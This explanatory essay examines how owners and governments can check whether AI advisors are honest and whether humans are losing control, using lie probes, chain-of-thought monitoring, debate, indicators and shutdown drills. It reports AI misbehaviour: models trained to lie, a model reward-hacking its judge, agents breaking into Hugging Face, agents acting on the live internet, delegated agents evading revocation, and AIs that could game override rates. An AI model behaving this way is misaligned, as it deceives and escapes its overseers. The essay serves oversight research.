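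Some earlier figures were too high. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and when they corrected it the probe caught 73%. On the models trained to lie, the same type of probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy was barely above chance because the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers.

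A clean result from such a probe would tell an owner little. Suppose that a probe flags 1% of honest answers. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 then means that it catches 31% of lies. If she starts with the 28% chance of egregious lying that Roger's guesses imply, and the advisor would lie about this question if it lied at all, the chance that an unflagged answer is a lie is

0.28 × 0.69 / (0.28 × 0.69 + 0.72 × 0.99) ≈ 21%

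That is a real improvement, but far from enough for a company to risk its survival on. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors will be useful alongside other tools, but they think claims such as "we are 95% sure this model doesn't believe it has this goal" are well out of reach. They also note that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and so could not report it even if it were honest.

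A probe has a clear advantage over a second AI advisor because it is too simple to have aims of its own. But the owner has to trust whoever labelled the examples and supplied the activations.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can check these steps for signs of deception. In the experiment about the user's sex, one model wrote that it knew the user was female and should deny it. An AI judge that read such reasoning did better on the trained liars than any other method. This was partly because the researchers had discarded examples in which the hidden belief didn't show in the reasoning.

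Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that this method depends on:

- The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex problems.
- The text is in language that people can read.
- It reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.
- The reader catches harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
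- Reading the text reveals more than watching what the model does.

A failure of any one of them can undermine the method. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), as its title indicates, treats faithfulness and monitorability as needing separate evidence. A reader may understand every line of a model's account even if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

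In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested the first condition on more than 30,000 questions. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes. That limit had doubled roughly every year for six years, and they expect it to pass 25 minutes by 2030, though with a lot of uncertainty. Seriously forecasting who will control a company in ten years should take a person far longer than that, so an advisor would probably still have to write down much of its analysis. But it might not need to write anything down to decide to leave one clause out of a summary, since that decision might take a person only seconds.

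OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the reasoning of the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence came mostly from tests designed to provoke the problem, and the model behaved better overall in OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has said that its newest model is harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible and informative.

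Monitoring an AI's written reasoning is still valuable while it works. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for this monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

An owner who relies on this method is trusting AI again if a second model does the reading, which is usually necessary when there is too much text for people to read. She is also trusting the developer. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading companies reports evidence on all five conditions, and that the evidence they do report comes largely from their own private tests. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators to repeat the audit with more access. This seems clearly right, since a company selling an advisor shouldn't be the only one to check whether the advisor's reasoning is readable.

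### Narrowing an argument to one claim

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In training, the AI that convinces the judge gets the reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one AI, Alice, argues that the owner will keep control of her company, and that her argument rests on 1,024 basic claims about contracts, votes and software. The owner can't check them all. The other AI, Bob, says the conclusion is false. Alice divides the argument into two halves of 512 claims, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They divide that half again, to 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. After ten halvings the dispute is about a single claim, say, that clause 14 requires the board's consent to change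 the auditors. The owner reads clause 14. (If Bob objects that two parts don't add up to the conclusion they are meant to support, she checks that step instead.)

If Alice's conclusion is false, something in her argument must be wrong, and Bob can point the owner to it. If the argument is sound, any claim he picks will turn out to be correct. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. With 1,024 steps, the judge has to read 13 binary digits: ten to identify the step, and three for its claimed result and two inputs. With about a million steps, she would need only 23. The human checking required therefore grows very slowly with the size of the argument. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited ability, so that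 an honest Bob always finds the mistake.

### When a debate fails

In practice, Bob may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, and this happened in early experiments without anyone planning it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims, and Alice has to identify one that is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

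The remedy works against false arguments, but it also rejects some true ones. It accepts an argument only if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose the owner is safe only if all 1,024 claims are true, and the claims are independent. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, she has about a 36% chance of being safe, but if each has a 99.8% chance, hers falls to about 13%. Nobody could judge claims about contracts and future votes to a tenth of a percentage point. A broad reassurance may often have this form, because it has to rule out every way of losing control, while a warning has to establish only one. This kind of debate would therefore tend to support warnings better than reassurances, which is the safer bias.

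A debate also fails when the judge can't assess the last claim. Anyone can check what clause 14 says by reading it, but the final dispute might be about whether shareholders will still bother to vote in 2040, which the contract can't settle. If the owner can see the contract only through the advisors' system, she has to trust an AI about clause 14 as well.

Debate has modestly improved human judges' accuracy in experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about science and technology. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the answers, right or wrong, accuracy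 did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1% and did better than a single adviser.

These results support asking two opposed AIs instead of one. But 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, and confidence only partly predicted accuracy. Among people who had read a debate and were at least 85% sure of their verdict, a quarter were wrong. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked best and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

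Replacing the human judge with an AI would be cheaper, but the results are mixed. In the same study, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed a small model called Gemma, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of 20 cases, at least 70% of the AI judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer, which is the more dangerous kind of error for an owner asking whether she is safe.

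### Advisors that share a mistake

Finally, a debate can't expose an error that both sides make. If Alice and Bob both believe an outdated share register, neither will challenge it. This is a serious weakness in most experiments, where the two debaters are copies of one model.

Advisors from different companies are probably more independent, but nobody should assume that they are fully so. They learn from much of the same public text, and developers use similar training methods. If a mistaken theory of how institutions lose power dominates that text, every advisor may repeat it. An owner who adds more advisors then gains less than she might expect. Suppose that the errors of any two advisors have a correlation of 0.6. The average of seven advisors' estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

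7 / (1 + 6 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5

independent ones, and no number of further advisors would bring the total above 1.7.

Carro and colleagues found some evidence that discussing a debate before giving a verdict helps panels of varied AI judges more than panels made up of one model. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of single-model panels fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly help either kind. In single-model panels of three, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected themselves only 17.7% of the time. In varied panels, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 25.8% of the time.

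The varied judges also played people with different backgrounds, so the models may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also assigned the judges their true or false beliefs, so this is only indirect evidence about mistakes that rival companies' advisors share naturally. Still, an owner is probably better off with three advisors from different makers than with seven copies of one advisor.

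Goldhaber wants advisors with shared methods of reasoning, so that people and governments can trust one another's advisors and act together on their advice. He imagines a public that turns against a dangerous race to build more powerful AI because everyone knows that everyone else has received the same advice. Shared methods would make it easier to agree, but the agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice is right, because a fault in the common method could lead the whole world to coordinate around the same mistake.

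### AI systems in the research itself

AI systems now do part of the research on these methods. For the lie-detection study of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote about 2,000 training questions for each test liar, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited the answers, and a version of GPT-5.5 judged the written reasoning. People designed the experiments, described what each liar should hide, and inspected the results by hand and with AI-written tests. Cooney and colleagues point out that using an AI judge means assuming the judge is trustworthy.

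In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues went further and trained a model entirely on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The model solved maths problems and got a reward when the judge accepted its answer. On its own, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

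The critic could also fool the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every case, so the researchers limited their length. They could tell that the judge was being fooled because they had the correct answers to the maths problems, which they kept out of the debate training and used only to measure the results. Without those answers, the model's rising rewards would have looked like success, and there are no such answers for whether people are losing control to AI.

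People still catch important mistakes in this field. One was the faulty threshold in the 2025 probe study. Another was an error in the first version of the theorem behind the remedy for obfuscated arguments, which three researchers found and fixed before becoming co-authors. Both corrections depended on somebody rechecking published work in detail. If AI systems take over that checking too, people will have to rely on AI to tell them whether the methods for checking AI are sound.

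### Proposals for trustworthy advisors

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask what would make it reasonable to trust AI systems that pursue knowledge on their own and shape what people know. They want such systems to demonstrate competence, be open to falsification and behave with intellectual virtue. They would support this with technical records of where information comes from and with "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. The dangers they list include people losing skills and human review of AI work becoming obsolete.

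They describe all three properties as verifiable, but some are harder to verify than others. People can test competence on questions with known answers, and an advisor is easier to refute if it states clearly what would prove it wrong. Virtue is much harder to establish because a dishonest advisor has a strong incentive to imitate it. Goldhaber expects "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to be building truthful AI and outsiders can't tell which ones are. Questioning, probes, written reasoning and debates could expose some dishonest advisors, but none of these methods can currently certify that an advisor is honest.

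Records of where information comes from would let the owner open the contract behind the advisor's summary and read it herself, but she couldn't use them to find out which documents the advisor had decided not to mention.

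## Checks that do not pass through the advisor

A company owner who can't tell whether her advisor is honest can still learn something from its answer, but a warning should change her mind much more than a reassurance. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that she is losing control of her company. An honest advisor would answer her question correctly 90% of the time. A compromised one, which serves somebody else or some aim of its own, always tells her that she is safe. She puts the chance of compromise at 60% if she is losing control and 10% if she isn't, because anyone gaining power at her expense has a reason to corrupt her advisor. (All these figures are invented.)

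If she is losing control, she will hear a reassurance 64% of the time: whenever the advisor is compromised, and in a tenth of the other cases. If she is still in control, she will hear one 91% of the time. A reassurance therefore lowers the chance that she is losing control only to

0.3 × 0.64 / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.91) ≈ 23%

The same answer from an advisor she knew to be honest would have lowered it to about 5%. Only an honest advisor ever warns her, which happens 36% of the time if she is losing control and 9% of the time if she isn't. A warning therefore raises the chance to

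0.3 × 0.36 / (0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.09) ≈ 63%

compared with 79% if she had known the advisor was honest.

The warning loses some value even though, in this example, it proves that the advisor isn't compromised. Honest advisors are more common among owners who are still in control, so learning only that hers was honest would lower the chance that she has lost control from 30% to 16%. The warning then raises it to 63%.

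The results depend on when advisors become compromised and what they do then:

| What the owner assumes | Chance after a reassurance | Chance after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor is certainly honest | 5% | 79% |
| Compromise has a 25% chance either way, and a compromised advisor always reassures | 13% | 79% |
| Compromise is likelier if she is losing control, and a compromised advisor always reassures | 23% | 63% |
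| Compromise is likelier if she is losing control, and a compromised advisor always gives the wrong answer | 25% | 45% |

In the last case, a compromised advisor also gives false warnings, perhaps to frighten the owner into dismissing a loyal manager. A warning is then much weaker evidence, though it still changes her estimate more than a reassurance does. Random false warnings would not have this effect. If a compromised advisor warned her half the time regardless of the truth, a warning would raise the chance that she is losing control to about 67%, because having a compromised advisor is itself a sign of losing control.

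Asking repeatedly may not help, and a long run of reassurances can even be a bad sign. Suppose she asks every month for a year, her situation doesn't change, and an honest advisor's mistakes are independent from month to month. Even if she were safe, an honest advisor would have a 72% chance of warning her at least once. Twelve reassurances in a row would therefore suggest that the advisor is compromised, and the chance that she is losing control would rise to 42%. Assuming independent mistakes makes this an extreme case, since an honest advisor that misreads a contract in March will probably misread it in April too.

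Human advisors can create a similar asymmetry. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's 1985 model to foreign policy and argued that a biased advisor's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral advisor's cannot. An AI sold by a company that profits from automation would be giving this kind of unexpected advice if it told the owner to automate less.

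### Reading the records

So far the advisor has given the owner only a yes or a no. But it can also support a warning with evidence she can inspect, like clause 14, whereas reassuring her means claiming that there is none to find.

The economic theory paper *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives a more general reason for this difference. In its model, an advisor may be able to prove what it learned but can't directly prove how it searched. The model assumes this because a trusted third party can often confirm facts about the world, while a search may be long and hard to monitor. This limit matters more for reassurances, which are only as good as the advisor's search, than for warnings, which depend mainly on what the advisor found.

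People also find a search that turns up nothing more convincing when it was thorough. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites experiments by Oaksford and Hahn in which people generally found positive evidence more convincing than an absence of evidence, though the absence still had a significant effect, especially after many attempts to find something. Giving weight to those attempts is reasonable if they took place, which the owner can partly test. She and her lawyer could slip a dangerous clause into a copy of one contract and see whether the advisor reports it. This would expose a careless search, but not an advisor that searches well and hides only the findings that matter to whoever compromised it.

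She can also read some contracts herself. Suppose the company has 400 and she has time for 40. She should choose them by lottery, so that the advisor can't steer her towards harmless ones, and ask the other parties for their copies. If 20 of the 400 contain a dangerous clause, she has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, her chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to reveal a widespread practice than a single exception, even if that exception is fatal.

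She can also compare a random sample with the advisor's summaries. If she finds three dangerous clauses that the advisor never mentioned, she has evidence against the advisor that didn't come from it. But she will miss arrangements that nobody wrote down, such as managers' habit of asking the system before they answer her. The other parties' records may also come from AI systems, in which case she has to look for something physical, such as cash, stock in a warehouse or a signature that somebody remembers giving.

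### Public indicators

People can also examine records about a whole society without asking an advisor. For example, statistics offices calculate labour's share of income by dividing what workers earn by national income. If AI replaces workers faster than new jobs appear, this share should fall. Companies and governments should also depend less on workers, and Kulveit and colleagues consider that dependence an important protection. But the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and it can stay high while people lose control, for instance if directors keep their salaries and approve whatever a system recommends.

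Forecasts might give earlier notice. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss Metaculus forecasts about automation, including a possible fall in overall employment by 2035, that differ strikingly from official US projections. Such a disagreement is a reason to look harder at the labour market now, before anyone can tell which forecast is right.

Another indicator is whether votes still change policy. Before an election, researchers could list 100 proposals, record what most voters want on each, and check two years later what the government did. They should separately report the results for proposals on which voters and AI companies disagree, because the overall score could mislead them. Suppose voters and companies agree on 80 of the proposals, and the government follows the voters on all 80 but on only four of the other 20. Policy then matches public opinion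 84% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when the companies want something else.

Even a low score on the disputed cases would need to be compared with a score from before AI. In a liberal democracy, a large majority can't simply order a company to close a data centre, because the law protects its owner. Companies and rich people also had disproportionate influence long before AI. The indicator can show that voters are losing influence, but not, by itself, that AI is the reason.

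Figures on how many people use AI are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, argues that they don't separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be getting more of what she wants, or she may no longer understand her own program. The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the image she has in mind has more power in this sense than one who picks the best of 50 images that an AI happened to produce.

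### The state of the monitoring proposals

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises three research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set out: distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring how well different remedies work. The paper also suggests that methods like time-series forecasting and long-term studies might detect small losses of control early, once the concept of gradual disempowerment is clearer. It says the field still needs a formal framework that defines the concept, even for military AI alone.

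In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) agree that no widely accepted measures exist, and propose some. They treat decisions as the work of coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and minimal if it needs every member to do so. Their measures would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

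In a seven-member investment committee that decides by majority, any four members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are 35 such coalitions, and if every member is human, all of them are entirely human. If the company gives three of the seats to AI systems, only one entirely human coalition remains, and it needs all four people to agree. The three systems, if they vote together, need to win over just one person. If a fourth seat goes to an AI, the systems can decide without any human support, and the remaining people can't decide anything on their own. Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which the same single minimal coalition decides every question, and they want people to monitor how far away it is.

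However, a count of seats can miss influence. If seven people vote but always follow the same AI's memo, all 35 coalitions look human. Moon and Boudreaux also describe "agenda control", in which AI systems choose which options reach the people who decide. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux says this would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. The committee could partly check for this by reviewing some of the rejected options. If an AI cuts 50 proposals to three, a secretary could draw five of the rejected 47 at random and mix them with the three before anyone sees which is which. If the members repeatedly prefer rejected proposals, they should find out what the AI has been selecting for. The check would still miss proposals that nobody had been willing to submit to such a system.

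A more ambitious plan was to combine many measures into one. In his August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said his co-author Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud expected building it to be very hard. To measure whether a group can still advocate for its own interests, researchers must define what it means for the group to want something and work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

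Nearly a year later, in July 2026, the disempowerment index was not among the three indexes Metaculus listed as published. Those covered the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030, and threats to US democracy. People may still be working on a disempowerment index, but the list had none for an owner or a government to consult.

An index of human disempowerment could work like the democracy index that Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes, which combined 153 forecasting questions at the time. One question asked whether a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, and 86 forecasters put the chance at 3.5%. The index rises when such probabilities rise. Anyone can read the questions, and a biased expert has limited room to influence the result. A disempowerment index could ask whether any large company's shareholders will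 replace its managing AI system against the board's wishes by 2030. But AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on short-range questions, so if many forecasters rely on them, the crowd's forecasts will partly reflect AI advice. Resolved questions would still be useful, as long as people establish the answers themselves.

A related project, the independent website *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and other parts of society. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of the power that different groups have to shape AI, modeled partly on existing democracy indexes. This measure could reveal a few companies gaining power over everyone else, but it might show no change if people in every group lost influence to AI at about the same rate.

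Researchers also tend to start with what they can measure. Sharma and colleagues wrote that they were in principle interested in every form of disempowerment but focused on one kind that affects individuals because it was tractable. This is a sensible start, but if people monitor only the tractable kinds, they may treat good results on those as evidence about the rest.

### Trying to take control back

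People can check whether they are able to overrule a system by trying to, rather than inferring it from statistics. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An owner can test whether each of these is still in place.

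To test her decision rights, she could reverse an order the managing system has placed and ask the supplier directly whether it received the change. To test whether she can replace the system, she could have a rival product or human managers run one department for a month. To test whether she can revise the arrangement, she could ask the board to withdraw one of the system's permissions and see whether anyone can make the change without the system's help.

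The last step is to test switching the whole system off. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence, describes how such a test could appear to succeed. An operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order. But another software agent, to which the system has delegated some of the work, keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The article calls for tests under stress in which people revoke authority from every delegated process, confirm the result from independent records, and keep essential work going without the AI.

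For the owner, independent records might include her bank's list of payments and her suppliers' order books. She should also record how long the company takes to resume its essential work. If that takes four hours one year, two days the next and three weeks the year after, she is losing the ability to manage without the system, even though she passed every test.

A real case shows why outside signs matter. According to the same article, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers, its staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They didn't have to ask the agents whether anything was wrong. (The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found no resulting harm outside the test.)

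These tests mainly detect practical obstacles, such as forgotten permissions, missing staff or contracts with no exit. They are worse at detecting a system that cooperates with drills because it recognises them. A drill also cannot show that the owner would know when to use her power.

People may also fail to step in even when the danger is in front of them. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. They could have taken over, so a test of the controls alone would not have revealed the problem.

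### Testing the people who approve

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system may handle. A falling override rate, say from 12% of recommendations last year to 1% now, may mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading the recommendations.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing reviewers by sending them cases they ought to reject. A supervisor could insert 20 bad recommendations among 1,000 real ones, without saying when, and cancel any approved ones before they do harm. If reviewers caught 18 last year and nine this year, they are paying less attention or have become worse at judging. Even a perfect score doesn't show that reviewers catch every such error, because reviewers who catch only 86% of them would still catch all 20 about one time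 in 20.

One commenter on the post thought this test would catch many failures, but mostly the kinds testers expect. It would also overlook institutional reasons oversight fails. A reviewer may see the problem and say nothing because she would be liable for the delay, or report it to a department that takes six months to respond. A better test would therefore follow each planted case until somebody stops it.

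Another measure is to make reviewers explain their decisions. *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, a Polish report by Kopalnia Wiedzy on work by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes how approval becomes routine as trust and fatigue build up. The three researchers propose that people state their reasons or assumptions before they approve something important. An inspector could then check whether the reasons fit the case. But a reviewer might have an AI write her reasons, so this would work best if she wrote them on paper in a room without AI access.

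### Keeping people who can judge unaided

The same report warns that supervisors who rarely have to take over from a machine may be out of practice when a difficult case arises. An organisation can schedule periods without AI to find out whether its staff are losing their skills.

For example, a tax office could choose one week in every quarter at random and have one department handle that week's cases without AI, from the original files. Outside inspectors would score the work. They should compare it mainly with earlier weeks without AI, because a comparison with ordinary weeks would only show how useful the AI is. If unaided staff found 40 serious errors per 1,000 returns three years ago and now find 25 in similar returns, they have probably lost some of their skill. The department would work without AI for about 8% of the year.

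Such weeks measure what people can still do, unlike a cap on how much advice people may follow, though they also provide some practice. They may miss a decline in slower kinds of judgement. Staff who can assess a tax return unaided may no longer be able to tell whether the tax system as a whole still responds to parliament, and nobody can test that in a week. Staff could also put their hardest cases aside until the AI is available again, so the inspectors should assign the cases.

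Some people would have to do more than practise occasionally. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to have kept their expertise and institutional knowledge. A company or parliament could employ a small permanent team that trains and works without AI, chooses its own records to examine, and gives its verdict before it sees the advisor's.

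Such a team could be valuable even if it were much less accurate than the advisor. Suppose its members are honest and answer the owner's question correctly 70% of the time, whether or not she is losing control. Their reassurance alone would lower the chance that she is losing control from 30% to about 16%. The advisor in the original example is right 90% of the time when honest, but because it may be compromised, its reassurance lowers the chance only to 23%. If the advisor reassures her and the team independently warns her, the chance rises to about 41%, and she has a good reason to investigate.

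The advantage depends on the team keeping its skill. If its accuracy fell below about 59%, its reassurance would be worth less than the advisor's. The team also needs its own information, because people who reason unaided from the advisor's summaries will repeat any omissions in them.

Recruitment is a serious problem. A young analyst might not want to spend years becoming good at something an AI does better, and her teachers may have relied on AI themselves. The organisation would have to pay her for a skill that seems useless in most years. The team will also miss the danger if it lies in financial arrangements too complicated for any unaided person to understand. The team could at least report that it doesn't understand them, and an owner who values her control could refuse to sign anything her human team can't follow.

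### When AI collects the figures

One objection to all these checks is that AI will soon carry them out. Statistics offices will use it to process surveys, auditors to read contracts, and journalists to explain the labour share. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate the conversations in their study of Claude users. If AI does all this work, people who turn from the advisor to the indicators may be consulting another AI.

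A check can use AI as long as someone would notice if a dishonest or mistaken AI changed the result. Suppose an AI calculates labour's share from a million company returns. Officials could pick 500 of them at random, telephone the companies and do the sums by hand. This would let them detect a large error in the AI's calculation. Some election officials check vote-counting machines similarly, by counting a sample of the paper ballots.

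This works for collection and arithmetic, but less well for interpretation. Two honest economists may agree that labour's share of income has fallen by five percentage points but disagree about whether workers have lost power. If everyone asks AI to settle that disagreement, they depend on it again for the conclusion. A team working without AI can help, as can publishing the figures before any AI has commented on them, but neither makes the question easier.

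A second objection is that people will manipulate the indicators. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human participation in decisions about matters such as war and critical infrastructure. A company could meet such a requirement by appointing people who agree to everything. If a regulator rewards high override rates, managers can order their staff to reject some harmless recommendations each week. An AI that aims to keep its authority could raise the override rate more subtly by making small mistakes for people to catch.

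Unannounced tests, planted errors and a changing set of measures would make this harder. They would also reduce the openness that makes the Metaculus index attractive, since people can't examine secret questions. A reasonable compromise is to publish the tests and results after a delay. Managers would also have less reason to distort the figures if nobody's pay depended on them.

The hardest objection is that people's idea of acceptable control may change with their circumstances. Boudreaux says that losing control might not feel like a loss, and could even be a relief because decisions seem to be getting easier. People who grow up after control has been lost may sincerely tell an interviewer that they have plenty of it, and testing the advisor's honesty would not reveal anything wrong with their answer.

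Researchers could at least measure how people's standards for human control shift. In 2027, a panel of citizens could read 50 descriptions of decisions, such as a minister approving an AI-written budget after an hour's discussion, and judge whether a person was really in control of each one. In 2037, a new panel would judge the same descriptions without dates. If the first panel said yes to 30 and the second to 42, standards have probably loosened, since the cases are identical.

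The result wouldn't show which panel was right, because the later one might know from experience that some kinds of delegation are harmless, and any measure of control involves a judgement about which choices matter. But governments could write down in advance what loss they would consider unacceptable, such as being unable to run the tax system for a month without AI, and require a public vote before anyone relaxes that limit. They would have to choose the limit by judgement, since researchers have not yet found the thresholds that Kulveit and colleagues asked for.
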